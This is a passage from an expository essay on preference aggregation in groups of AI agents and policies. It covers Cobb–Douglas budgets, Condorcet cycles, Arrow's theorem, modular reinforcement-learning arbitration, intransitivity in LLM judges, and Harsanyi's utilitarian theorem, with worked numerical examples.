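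In the first section, the coding agent and the research agent had 40 credits each and spent 32 and 8 of them on tokens. Suppose they always spend these fractions, 0.8 and 0.2, of their budgets on tokens and the rest on searches. Economists call such preferences Cobb–Douglas, and the coding agent's utility function is x₁^0.8 · x₂^0.2, where x₁ is blocks of tokens and x₂ is searches. The group spends 40 of its 80 credits on tokens at any prices, so it acts like one agent with a fraction of 0.5. If the developer gives the coding agent 90% of the budget, the group still acts like one agent, but now with a fraction of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

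Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, show that this averaging works for all homothetic preferences. Let Eₖ(p) be the least that member k must spend at prices p to get one unit of utility. A homothetic member's purchase of a good is its budget times the effect of the good's price on ln Eₖ. Adding purchases therefore amounts to adding these logarithms, weighted by budget shares βₖ:

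ln E(p) = Σ βₖ ln Eₖ(p)

The average describes the group's preferences. For the two agents, it is 0.5 ln p₁ + 0.5 ln p₂ with equal budgets and 0.74 ln p₁ + 0.26 ln p₂ with the 90/10 split.

However, the group's ordering changes when the budget split changes. At the first section's prices (1 credit for a block and 4 for a search), the group buys 40 blocks and 10 searches with equal budgets, and 59.2 blocks and 5.2 searches with the 90/10 split. Both bundles cost 80 credits, so the group could have bought either one under either split. An outsider who saw only the totals and didn't know the split had changed would conclude that the group had no ordering.

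*Why Subagents*, an essay on systems made up of smaller agents, argues that financial markets generally have no utility function because the distribution of wealth is a hidden variable that the market's choices change. The same could happen to agents that bet against each other or carry unspent credits over to the next task. Setting their allowances at the start wouldn't keep the group's preferences fixed.

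Prices can also change how wealth is split if members start with goods instead of credits. Suppose the coding agent holds 10 blocks and the research agent holds 10 searches. When blocks and searches cost the same, each agent has half the wealth and the group's fraction is 0.5. When a block costs nine times as much as a search, the coding agent has 90% of the wealth and the fraction is 0.74. So Eisenberg's theorem gives a different ordering at each relative price, and Mantel's result applies instead. *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) uses this freedom to build a group with a prescribed total demand out of members with homothetic preferences. Many of these members have the same Cobb–Douglas utility function and differ only in which good they hold.

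Fixed budgets without homothetic preferences don't guarantee that the total acts like one chooser, as policies A and B showed with 10 credits each. Neither policy's preferences can be homothetic. On Tuesday, A could have bought (5, 2.5), its Monday mix scaled up to 10 credits, but chose (4, 3). If A's preferences were homothetic, it would also like 90% of what it chose, (3.6, 2.7), at least as much as 90% of what it turned down, (4.5, 2.25). It would then prefer (3.6, 2.7) to (4, 2), because (4.5, 2.25) contains more of both goods than (4, 2). But on Monday it could afford (3.6, 2.7) and bought (4, 2) instead. The same calculation rules out homothetic preferences for B. A developer can also test for homothetic preferences directly by doubling an agent's allowance at unchanged prices and checking whether all its purchases double.

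An ordering found in this way can be very different from the members' own. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev consider members who each spend their whole budget on the one good they want. As a group, they have Cobb–Douglas preferences, and the fraction spent on each good equals the share of the total budget held by the members who want it. The group seems willing to give up some of one good for enough of another, though no member would give up any of the good they want.

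The difference matters when someone uses the group's utility function to judge whether a change is good for the members. In another of Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's examples, a group with 3 credits spends 1 on good 1 and 2 on good 2. The price of good 1 then rises from 1 to 32, while the price of good 2 falls from 64 to 32. If every member splits its budget between the goods in the same proportions as the group, the change is as bad for them as losing half their credits. But the same purchases could come from two members, one with 1 credit who wants only good 1 and one with 2 credits who wants only good 2. The first loses the equivalent of almost 1 credit, while the second can buy twice as much as before, which is like gaining 2 credits. In this case the members gain overall, although the group's total demand is the same as when every member splits its budget.

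### A central allocator

The split can change and the group can still act like one consumer. Samuelson (1956) proved that a community in general has no preference ordering over total quantities, and then considered the family as a special case. A family acts like one consumer if it agrees on an index W(U₁, …, U_H), which rises with each member's utility, and always divides its money to maximize W.

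The group's utility for a total bundle x is the highest value of W that it can reach by dividing x among the members. Oyama proves that the group's purchases maximize this utility within its budget. Let v be the highest value of W that the allocator can reach by dividing the budget at current prices. Any division of an affordable bundle costs no more than the budget, so the allocator could have given each member enough to buy its part. No affordable bundle can therefore score above v, and the bundle the group buys scores v. The proof doesn't require the members' preferences to be homothetic or similar.

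The best split usually changes with prices, but it doesn't for Cobb–Douglas members if W is a weighted sum of the logarithms of their utilities. The allocator then gives each member a fixed share of the budget equal to its weight. The coding and research agents have 40 credits each, so they already behave as if an allocator weighted them equally.

A group with such an allocator must pool its income. If a developer gives 10 extra credits to the coding agent, the group must buy the same total as if the research agent had received them, because the allocator will redivide the budget anyway. Income pooling is easy to test, and it tends to fail in real families. Chiappori and Ekeland report strong evidence that it matters which spouse receives a payment.

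Even if the test succeeds, the developer can't infer the members' utilities from the group's total. An equally weighted pair of agents that spends half its combined budget on tokens could consist of agents who spend 0.8 and 0.2 of their budgets on tokens, or 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.5 each. Every agent pays the same price for tokens, so these pairs have the same total at any price, and the developer needs to see what each agent bought to tell them apart.

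Trained systems with exactly this kind of allocator are hard to find. RCR-Router, which divides a team's shared memory, has an allocator, but its training reward doesn't include the agents' utilities. A mixture-of-experts network has a router that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, but it isn't clear that these sub-networks have preferences for the router to weigh. The closest match may be a team whose developer regularly moves credits to the agents that make the best use of them.

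Samuelson's argument doesn't depend on the members' utilities, however. It also works for an allocator that ranks divisions of the goods by some other fixed standard, because the group's utility for a total can be the score of the best division of that total. So a learned router that bought resources at posted prices and divided them to maximise task reward would give its group a utility function. That function would describe the router, and it could violate the Pareto condition by ignoring what every member prefers. It would also be reliable only to the extent that the router maximises the reward, and a router trained at only one set of prices may not do so at others.

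### Members who can compensate each other

If utility is transferable, a group has one utility function even without an agreed index. Utility is transferable if we can scale each member's utility so that, for any given prices and total budget, the most the members' utilities can add up to is a fixed sum, ΣUₕ = K, which they can divide as they like. If each member consumes its goods separately, utility is transferable only when preferences are quasi-linear.

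Shared goods make the idea more interesting, because simply adding up separate demand functions doesn't work for them. Chiappori and Ekeland cite a 1983 result by Theodore Bergstrom and Richard Cornes, who showed that with shared goods X, utility is transferable if and only if the members' utilities can take the form

Uₕ = uₕ(x₂, …, X) + G(X)x₁.

The function uₕ can differ between members, but G must be the same for all of them. Shared goods may change the value of another unit of good 1, as long as they change it equally for everyone.

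Suppose two agents can save credits or transfer them to each other, and both could use a search index that costs 10 credits. The index is worth 7 credits to one agent and 6 to the other, so neither would buy it alone, but both gain if the first pays 5.5 and the second pays 4.5. If it were worth only 5 and 4 credits, no division of the cost would leave both better off. The group should therefore buy the index exactly when the sum of the values exceeds the cost, whichever agent holds the credits. Any group that doesn't waste opportunities to make everyone better off will maximise the sum of its members' utilities, provided each member has some credits left.

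The members of such a group agree about everything except who gets the leftover credits. Chiappori and Ekeland find this implausible for families, because it means parents never disagree about how much to spend on a child's education. It is less implausible for software agents whose designer has given them a common currency, but each agent would have to value credits at the same constant rate. An agent that stops valuing credits once its task is done, for example, can't be compensated with more of them.

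### A representative from the same family of preferences

A group's utility function may have a different form from its members' utility functions. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when it has the same form. They write each member's utility as V(x; a), where x is its allocation and a is a number such as its risk aversion. With weights λᵢ that add up to one, a representative agent with parameter ā must satisfy

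Σ λᵢV(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢxᵢ; ā)

for every possible allocation. The average utility must equal the representative's utility from the average allocation.

They prove that this is possible only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), with the same c for everyone. To see why, give a little more to one member and take a little from another so that the weighted average stays the same. The right side doesn't change, so the gain on the left must exactly cancel the loss. This has to be true wherever the two members start, so another unit must always be worth the same to everybody. Since h(a) doesn't affect any choice, the members all have the same preferences and don't mind risk. (The actual proof doesn't assume that V has a slope, only that it is continuous.)

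Their main example is about risk aversion. A common formula for the utility of a reward x is

V(x; a) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a),

where a is between 0 and 1 and a higher a means more caution. Economists measure this caution by −xV″/V′, which equals a for rewards of any size. Now suppose several members receive the same reward, and the group's utility U is a weighted sum of theirs. The group's measure is

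−xU″/U′ = Σ λᵢaᵢx^(−aᵢ) / Σ λᵢx^(−aᵢ),

which changes with x unless all members have the same a. With two equally weighted members at 0.2 and 0.8, it is about 0.76 for a reward of 0.01, 0.5 for a reward of 1, and 0.24 for a reward of 100. The group is almost as cautious as its cautious member when rewards are small and almost as bold as its bold member when they are large. No single value of a describes it. If the members receive separate rewards, no function of the average reward will do either, unless every a is zero.

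But this group is coherent, because U gives every reward a number, rises with the reward, and ranks all gambles over it. U just does not belong to the family that the formula describes. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge that a group that shares its consumption has a representative if the representative's utility can be any concave function, because a weighted average of concave functions is concave.

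Jackson and Yariv's condition for separate allocations is also stricter than coherence in another way, because the equation must hold even for allocations that nobody would choose. Logarithmic utilities fail this condition, but the coding and research agents, whose preferences we can write as 0.8 ln x₁ + 0.2 ln x₂ and 0.2 ln x₁ + 0.8 ln x₂, still have a group ordering of the same form when their allowances are fixed. In Eisenberg's theorem, a total's score depends only on its best division, so wasteful divisions of the same total don't lower it. Showing that a group has no utility function therefore requires a different argument from Jackson and Yariv's.

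Their theorem is more useful as a warning about measurement. That is closer to what they intended, since they were criticising economists who apply one person's utility formula to a whole population. A researcher who uses a formula that fits each member to estimate a group's risk aversion from small gambles may poorly predict the group's choices about large gambles.

When the members evaluate the same outcome, as the parts of an ensemble do, the restriction is weaker. V must have the form h(a)f(x) + g(x). Policies satisfy this if their utilities are weighted sums of the same two quantities and differ only in the relative weight. For example, if each policy's utility is a × accuracy − length, the average of these utilities has the same form, with a replaced by its average.

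A group's total can fail to act like one chooser when its members discount delayed rewards at different rates. Suppose one policy multiplies a reward's value by 0.5 for each day of delay, another multiplies it by 0.9, and the group averages their utilities. The group prefers 10 points today to 13 tomorrow, since 13 × 0.7 is only 9.1. It also prefers 13 points in six days to 10 in five, by about 3.6 to 3.1. But if it averages again with equal weights when the fifth day comes, it will take the 10 points instead of waiting for the 13 as planned. Jackson and Yariv showed that weighted sums of members with different discount rates always have this problem. The group can avoid it by multiplying each policy's weight by that policy's discount factor each day, but by the fifth day the patient policy would have about 95% of the weight.

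## What happens when the members vote?

Agents with separate allowances can each buy what they like, but the models behind one chatbot or the controllers of one robot must together produce a single reply or movement. Voting is an obvious way to choose it, since it needs no common scale of utility.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose a coding agent contains three policies that must choose between patching a bug (A), rewriting the module (B) and asking the user (C). Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

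- Policy 1: A, B, C
- Policy 2: B, C, A
- Policy 3: C, A, B

Each policy has a coherent preference ordering. But Policies 1 and 3 prefer A to B, Policies 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and Policies 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preference forms what economists call a Condorcet cycle.

Suppose the agent follows the majority and hears about its options one at a time. It plans to patch the bug. When it is offered the chance to ask the user instead, it switches by two votes to one. It then switches from asking to rewriting, and from rewriting back to patching. If each switch costs a credit, the agent has spent three credits to return to its original plan, and it will repeat the cycle if it gets the same offers again.

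If the agent drops every option that loses a vote, it settles on one option, but which one depends on the order of the votes. When A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. When B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. When C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B. The option that comes last always wins, so whoever sets the order controls which option the agent chooses.

Voting on all three options at once doesn't produce an ordering either. A rule that treats all members alike and all options alike must produce a three-way tie here, as *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) points out. If the tie reflected an ordering, B would also be among the choices when only A and B are available, but A beats B by two votes to one.

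*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that strict majorities can form a three-option cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with any number of members from three up, except four. With four members, each strict majority needs at least three votes, so the cycle needs at least nine. But a member with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps, so four members can supply at most eight.

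Adding a fourth member still doesn't guarantee an ordering. If the coding agent gains another policy that ranks the options A, B, C, then A beats B and B beats C, each by three votes to one. Transitivity then requires A to beat C, but A and C tie with two votes each.

The counting argument also shows that requiring a large enough supermajority rules out cycles. In a cycle of k options, each member can agree with at most k − 1 of the k steps, so at least one step has the support of no more than (k − 1)/k of the members. An agent that changes plans only with more than two thirds of the votes therefore can't cycle through three options. Ruling out a cycle of ten options requires more than nine tenths. Such an agent leaves many pairs unranked, so its preferences are incomplete.

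If three members each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. Policies trained on similar data probably agree more than random rankings do, which would make cycles rarer.

### Any pattern of wins is possible

With more options, majorities can form more complicated patterns than a circle. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any finite set of options and any choice of winner for each pair, some group of members with consistent rankings will produce exactly those majorities.

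The construction adds two members for each pair. Suppose X should beat Y. One new member ranks X first, Y second, and the other options after them in any order. Its partner ranks the other options first, in the reverse order, then X, then Y. Both prefer X to Y, which gives X a lead of two votes. They disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Repeating this for every pair produces the desired pattern. For the circle above, it produces six members, two copies of each of the three coding policies.

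With m options this takes m(m − 1) members, or 90 for ten options. *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* credits Richard Stearns with a construction that needs only about m, and Paul Erdős and Leo Moser later reduced the number to the order of m/log m. Very small groups can't produce every pattern. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, which allow 2^4950 patterns of wins, while one member can rank the options in about 2^525 ways. Nine members therefore have at most 2^4725 combinations of rankings, too few to produce every pattern.

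This result is the voting counterpart of the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. It is stronger in one respect, because total excess demand always has three properties, while the only restriction on the majority pattern is the trivial one that X and Y can't both beat each other. The mathematician Donald Saari used the study of voting paradoxes to extend the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem from one fixed set of goods to all its subsets of two or more.

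Similarity among the members helps much more with votes than with totals, though. If more than half the members have the same ranking, that is the majority's ranking, whatever the others prefer. Kirman and Koch's result showed that total demand has no such guarantee, so ten copies of one model are more likely to have a single ordering when they vote than when their demands are added up. Like the theorem about demand, McGarvey's theorem gives no reason to think that the strange patterns are common.

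### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule might simply be the wrong rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some problem of this kind. He asked for a rule that turns the members' rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out:

- Social Ordering: the result is always an ordering, never a cycle.
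- Unrestricted Domain: the rule works for any rankings the members might have.
- Weak Pareto: the group meets the Pareto condition.
- Non-Dictatorship: no single member's strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: how the group ranks X against Y depends only on how the members rank X against Y.

With at least two members and three options, no rule meets all five.

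One standard proof uses the Condorcet cycle. A set of members is decisive if, for any X and Y, the group prefers X to Y whenever every member of the set does. By Weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Split any decisive set into two parts, P and Q, and suppose P ranks the options A, B, C; Q ranks them B, C, A; and everyone else ranks them C, A, B.

Both teams prefer B to C, so the group does too. The group must then prefer A to C or B to A. Otherwise, because it has an ordering, it would rank C at least as high as A and A at least as high as B, and therefore C at least as high as B. Only P prefers A to C, and only Q prefers B to A, so one of the teams gets its way against everybody else. By Independence, it would do so whatever the members thought of the third option, and we can show with a short further argument that a team with this power over one pair has it over all pairs. So this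 smaller team is decisive as well. We can keep splitting until a single member is left, who is a dictator.

Any actual method of combining policies has to give something up:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Social Ordering, because of cycles |
| Most first choices wins | Independence |
| Points for each place in a ranking (the Borda count) | Independence |
| Highest sum of utilities | The restriction to rankings, since it needs a common scale |
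| A veto for every member | Social Ordering, because many pairs stay unranked |
| One lead policy that always decides | Non-Dictatorship |
| Members trained to have similar rankings | Unrestricted Domain |
| A member drawn at random | A fixed group ranking |

Without Independence, removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose three policies rank three replies A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. If the reply with the most first choices wins, A wins with three votes. Without C, B beats A by four votes to three. An ensemble that votes on finished answers can have this problem when B and C are the same answer in different words.

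Reinforcement learning already uses many voting methods. Designers often train several estimates of an action's Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking it, and combine them to choose an action. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (Chourasia and Singla, 2019) matches the common ways of combining them to voting rules. Majority Voting Q-learning picks the action that the most estimates rank first, Rank Voting Q-learning is a Borda count, and Average Q-learning adds up utilities. Bootstrapped Q-learning draws one estimate at random and follows it for a whole episode, which is a lottery among voters.

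### Modules with conflicting goals

The estimates in such an ensemble are all based on the same reward. In modular reinforcement learning, by contrast, each part of an agent has its own reward, and an arbitrator combines the parts' preferences into one action. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), the arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values across the parts.

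Adding the modules' Q-values works only if their rewards are on the same scale. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) gives the example of a bunny with a wolf on its right and food just beyond the wolf. The food-finding module gives moving right a Q-value of 0.8 and moving left 0.62. The wolf-avoiding module gives them −0.4 and 0.95. The sums are 0.4 for right and 1.57 for left, so the bunny moves left and survives. If the programmer of the food module had made all its rewards ten times larger, the sums would be 7.6 and 7.15, and the bunny would walk into the wolf, even though neither module's ranking of the two moves would have changed.

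An arbitrator that used only rankings would avoid this problem but run into Arrow's theorem. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, credit this observation to a 2006 paper by Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas, who treated an agent as a society of modules. With three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all five of these conditions: it handles any set of modules, takes an action that every module prefers, ignores irrelevant actions when comparing two others, makes the same choice if a module's Q-values are rescaled, and never lets one module always determine the choice.

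The result applies Arrow's theorem, which assumes that the group has an ordering. The arbitrator must therefore rank the actions, or at least choose consistently from every possible menu. A robot that always has the same four moves only has to pick one of them. It could take the move that the most modules rank first and break ties alphabetically. This rule respects unanimous preferences, ignores the scale of Q-values and has no dictator. Because the same moves are always available, the robot may never face a menu that exposes an inconsistency.

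Rescaling also has to include adding a constant, not just multiplying. If all Q-values are positive, an arbitrator can rank actions by the product of the modules' Q-values. Multiplying one module's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same, and the product meets the other requirements too. This method fails only if the arbitrator must also ignore a constant added to one module's Q-values. That requirement is fair, because such a constant can appear without any change in the module's preferences. For example, in an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.1 to a module's reward at every step raises all its Q-values by 1.

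Bhat and colleagues proposed a "benevolent dictator" instead, and Simpkins and Isbell built one. Their arbitrator, Arbi-Q, receives its own reward of 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. It learns which module to follow in each situation. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that added the modules' Q-values scored lower than before, while Arbi-Q did as well as before.

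As with a central allocator of credits, any stable ordering in the bunny's behaviour describes the arbitrator. But this arbitrator can only pick some module's favourite action, so it can never take a compromise that every module ranks second.

Voting separately at every step can also leave every member worse off. Suppose three modules each need a different one of three files, and deleting a file gives 1 point to each module that doesn't need it and takes 3 points from the one that does. The modules vote two to one to delete each file, and each module ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. All three would have preferred to delete nothing, so the sequence of votes violates the Pareto condition.

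The modules could vote on complete policies instead, but there are usually infinitely many. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) deals with this by measuring volumes in the space of possible behaviours. Roughly, each module scores a policy by the share of all possible policies that it ranks lower. Rescaling a module's rewards doesn't change that share, so voting rules such as the Borda count become usable. But the share depends on which other policies are possible, so Independence is still a problem.

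### Three ways out

Cycles disappear if the members' rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options fit along a single line so that each member has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that, if the number of members is odd, majority voting then yields an ordering with the median member's favourite at the top.

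To see why, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two majorities share at least one member, so somebody voted for both A over B and B over C, and that member puts C last. In the same way, somebody must put A last and somebody must put B last. With single-peaked rankings, the option between the other two on the line is nobody's last choice, so the cycle can't occur. Each of the three coding policies puts a different option last, so no line makes Condorcet's rankings single-peaked. Morreau (2025) suggests in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that readers check this for themselves.

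Policies voting on how many tokens to spend on an answer may well have single-peaked rankings, since each could have an ideal length. But a policy that ranks a half-finished answer below both a thorough answer and no answer is not single-peaked, because its last choice lies in the middle. When options differ in both length and risk, there may be no natural way to arrange them along a line. If the number of members is even, the designer can add fixed dummy votes to make the total odd, provided these are single-peaked too.

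The group can also avoid a circular ranking by counting how strongly members prefer one option to another. Adding up their utilities gives each option a single number, so the options can always be ranked. Suppose Policy 1 values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, Policy 2 values them at 0, 10 and 1, and Policy 3 at 4, 0 and 10. These numbers fit the individual rankings that produced the circle above, but the totals are 14, 19 and 11, so the group prefers B to A and A to C. As the bunny example shows, this ordering is only as meaningful as the common scale, and a developer who combines modules from different sources may not have one.

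A group can also pick a member at random and choose the option that member ranks highest. Each decision then follows a consistent ranking, no member is permanently in charge, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on how many members prefer A to B. However, if the coding agent draws a new policy for every decision, it can still go from A to C to B and back to A. Drawing once per task makes it consistent within the task, though it may behave differently in the next one.

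Following one member for a while can work better than having all the members vote. Chourasia and Singla trained ensembles of ten Q-value estimates on grid puzzles with very rare rewards, using 48 random maps for each puzzle. In one puzzle, the agent had to find a key and reach an object in a locked room. Bootstrapped Q-learning, which follows one member at a time, scored 0.90, while Majority Voting scored 0.53, Average Q-learning 0.10 and Rank Voting 0.09. These puzzles reward exploration, so the results don't support choosing members by lottery in an agent that has already learned its task.

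A more refined lottery bases its probabilities on majority votes between pairs of options. Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, recommends these "maximal lotteries" for training language models on people's conflicting preferences. If we repeatedly draw an option from such a lottery and put it to a vote against any fixed rival, the lottery's average margin is never negative. If one option beats each of the others in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it.

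Suppose two policies rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by one. The maximal lottery picks A with 60% probability and B and C with 20% each. Against B, for example, A's one-vote win 60% of the time exactly offsets C's three-vote loss 20% of the time.

Maura Rivero describes maximal lotteries as the only random rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions. But those conditions have to be adapted to apply to lotteries, and the adapted version doesn't require transitivity. Under this version, a member prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give it the better result. These preferences can form a cycle even for one member with a consistent ranking of outcomes, just as there are sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. So maximal lotteries give the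 group a principled way to choose, but not an ordering of lotteries.

### Cycles among model judges

Developers often have a language model judge which of two replies is better, and sometimes use a panel of such judges. Cycles in these judgments are a practical problem when developers want to rank many replies or models.

A single judge can produce cycles for the same reason as a committee. Suppose a model compares replies in pairs on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and favours the one that wins on at least two of the three. If accuracy ranks the replies A, B, C, clarity ranks them B, C, A, and brevity ranks them C, A, B, the model will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random errors can also cause cycles, especially when the replies are about equally good.

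*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on sets of three models in four scenarios with different quality gaps between the models. GPT-4-Turbo produced non-transitive verdicts in all four, generally more when the models were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them more often, at about the same rate in every scenario. According to the paper, GPT-3.5-Turbo often couldn't tell good outputs from bad ones, so its biases determined its verdicts.

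*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared methods of getting a verdict from an LLM judge. A method counts as transitive if, whenever it rates reply 1 above reply 2 and reply 2 at least as high as reply 3, it also rates reply 1 above reply 3. One pairwise method had an intransitivity rate of 8.6% on the Nectar benchmark, 7.9% on RM-Bench and 3.3% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o was more consistent than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. All these judges are now old, and the stronger judge did better in both studies, so current models may well produce fewer cycles.

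Rewording the instructions doesn't seem to help much. *ELSPR* (2025) cites an earlier attempt in which six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. *ELSPR* instead graphs which replies a judge preferred to which others, and uses the graph to remove inconsistent preferences from the data for training judges.

A majority vote of several judges should remove many cycles if they come from independent random errors, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, when independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. Even on the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. This experiment measured accuracy and not cycles, but it suggests that a panel won't reliably correct a cycle caused by a bias its judges share. Correlation also has a benefit,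 because judges with nearly the same consistent ranking are unlikely to create a new cycle by voting. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is on each comparison, so that better verdicts can count for more.

Most published counts of preference cycles are for single judges, so it is hard to tell how often a panel's majority preferences form a cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that intransitivity is more common among items of similar quality, where a panel's votes are also most likely to be close.

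Developers can avoid cycles by having the judge score each reply separately and comparing the scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found negligible intransitivity with such methods, and if each reply gets a single number, cycles are impossible. But these scores may be worse judgments. *Who can we trust?* reviews research in which pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to what people prefer.

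## When does agreement among members force a weighted sum of utilities?

Adding members' utilities avoids circular rankings, but so does multiplying them or scoring each option by its utility to the least satisfied member. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a reason to prefer addition by proving that if the members and the group all treat risk consistently, and the group shares its members' preferences whenever they all agree, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

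### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which are probability distributions over a fixed set of outcomes. For example, a coding agent chooses a lottery when it tries a patch that works nine times in ten. There are three assumptions:

- Every member maximises the expected value of some utility function.
- The group does too, using the same probabilities as the members.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

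The third assumption is the Pareto condition with indifference in place of preference. It follows that for every outcome x,

u(x) = c + Σ wᵢuᵢ(x),

where u is the group's utility function, uᵢ is member i's, and the weights wᵢ are the same for all outcomes.

Suppose a coding agent has two policies. A quick patch has utility 1 for policy 1 and 0 for policy 2, a full rewrite has utility 0 for policy 1 and 1 for policy 2, and a compromise has utility 0.5 for each. Both policies are indifferent between the compromise and a fair coin flip between the patch and the rewrite. But a group that scores each outcome by the lower of the two utilities prefers the compromise, which scores 0.5, to the coin flip, where either result scores 0. If the compromise had utility 0.4 for each policy, both would prefer the coin flip, and the group would still choose the compromise.

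*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short general proof. Each utility function is treated as a vector with one number per outcome. The group's vector then splits into a weighted sum of the members' vectors plus a constant vector, and a remainder r that is perpendicular to all of them. Suppose we start with a lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely and shift the probabilities slightly in the direction of r. Because r is perpendicular to the constant vector and to every member's vector, the probabilities still add up to one and no member's expected utility changes. The group's expected utility rises unless r is zero. But the group must be indifferent when all its members are, so r is zero and the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. In the coding example, r points from the patch and the rewrite towards the compromise.

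The weights can still be negative, because a group that always preferred the opposite of what its members preferred would satisfy all three assumptions. Hänni shows that negative weights are ruled out if we also require the group to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does.

The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that a group has a utility function, and shows what form that function must take. A group whose votes produce cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) violates the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

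The second assumption also rules out a concern for fairness. Suppose a group is equally willing to give its only processor to policy 1 or to policy 2. If the group maximises expected utility, it must also be indifferent between giving the processor to policy 1 and flipping a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair-minded group could reasonably prefer the coin flip.

Perhaps a group should not always follow its members. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about an AI that would act on everybody's combined preferences, defends the weighted sum by arguing that any other rule could lead to a choice that every person thinks is worse. But a developer may want a safety filter to overrule every member. If every policy in an agent favours a dangerous command, the filter should block it, even though this violates the Pareto condition. The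 group can still maximise expected utility if we count the filter as another member.

### The weights and the scales

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't specify them. Each member's utility function has an arbitrary unit, so multiplying the function by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that a suitable choice of units always turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one. An unweighted sum is therefore no evidence that the group treats its members equally.

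If a group already has a utility function, we can infer its members' weights from its choices. Suppose two policies each have utilities scaled from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Suppose also that one outcome is best for both, another is worst for both, and a third is best for policy 1 and worst for policy 2. Policy 1's weight is the probability p at which the group is indifferent between the third outcome and a lottery that gives the shared best outcome with probability p and the shared worst outcome otherwise. Policy 2's weight is 1 − p. This method doesn't work for identical members, because only the sum of their weights affects the group's choices.

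A developer who is still building the group has no such choices to go by. The developer could rescale every member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and weight them equally, but the result then depends on which outcomes are on the list. In the first section's example, two policies value A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and a third values them at 0, 8 and 10. After rescaling, A totals 2, B about 2.13 and C 1, so B wins. Suppose the list also includes an outcome D, worth 0 to the first two policies and −90 to the third. The third policy's rescaled values for A, B and C become 0.9, 0.98 and 1. The totals are then 2.9, about 2.31 and 1, so A wins, even though no policy prefers D to any other outcome. This violates Independence, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

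Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different doubt, that the theorem's utilities, which come from choices between lotteries, may not measure how good an outcome is for a member. Many other scales would rank the outcomes in the same order with different gaps between them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the word "well-being" was never precise enough to pick out one of these scales, so Harsanyi was free to use the one that lotteries provide. This dispute matters for judging whether a group treats its members well. The lottery scale is the right one for predicting what the group will choose, because it describes how each member handles risk.

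### A bet that both members want

Harsanyi's members agree about probabilities, but policies that learned from different data may not. Suppose two members can bet on whether some event s will happen, with these gains and losses in utility:

| | If s happens | If it doesn't | Believed probability of s | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Member 2 | −1 | +1 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
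| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

Both members prefer taking the bet. A group that adds their utilities with equal weights is indifferent to the bet whatever it believes about s, so it violates the Pareto condition.

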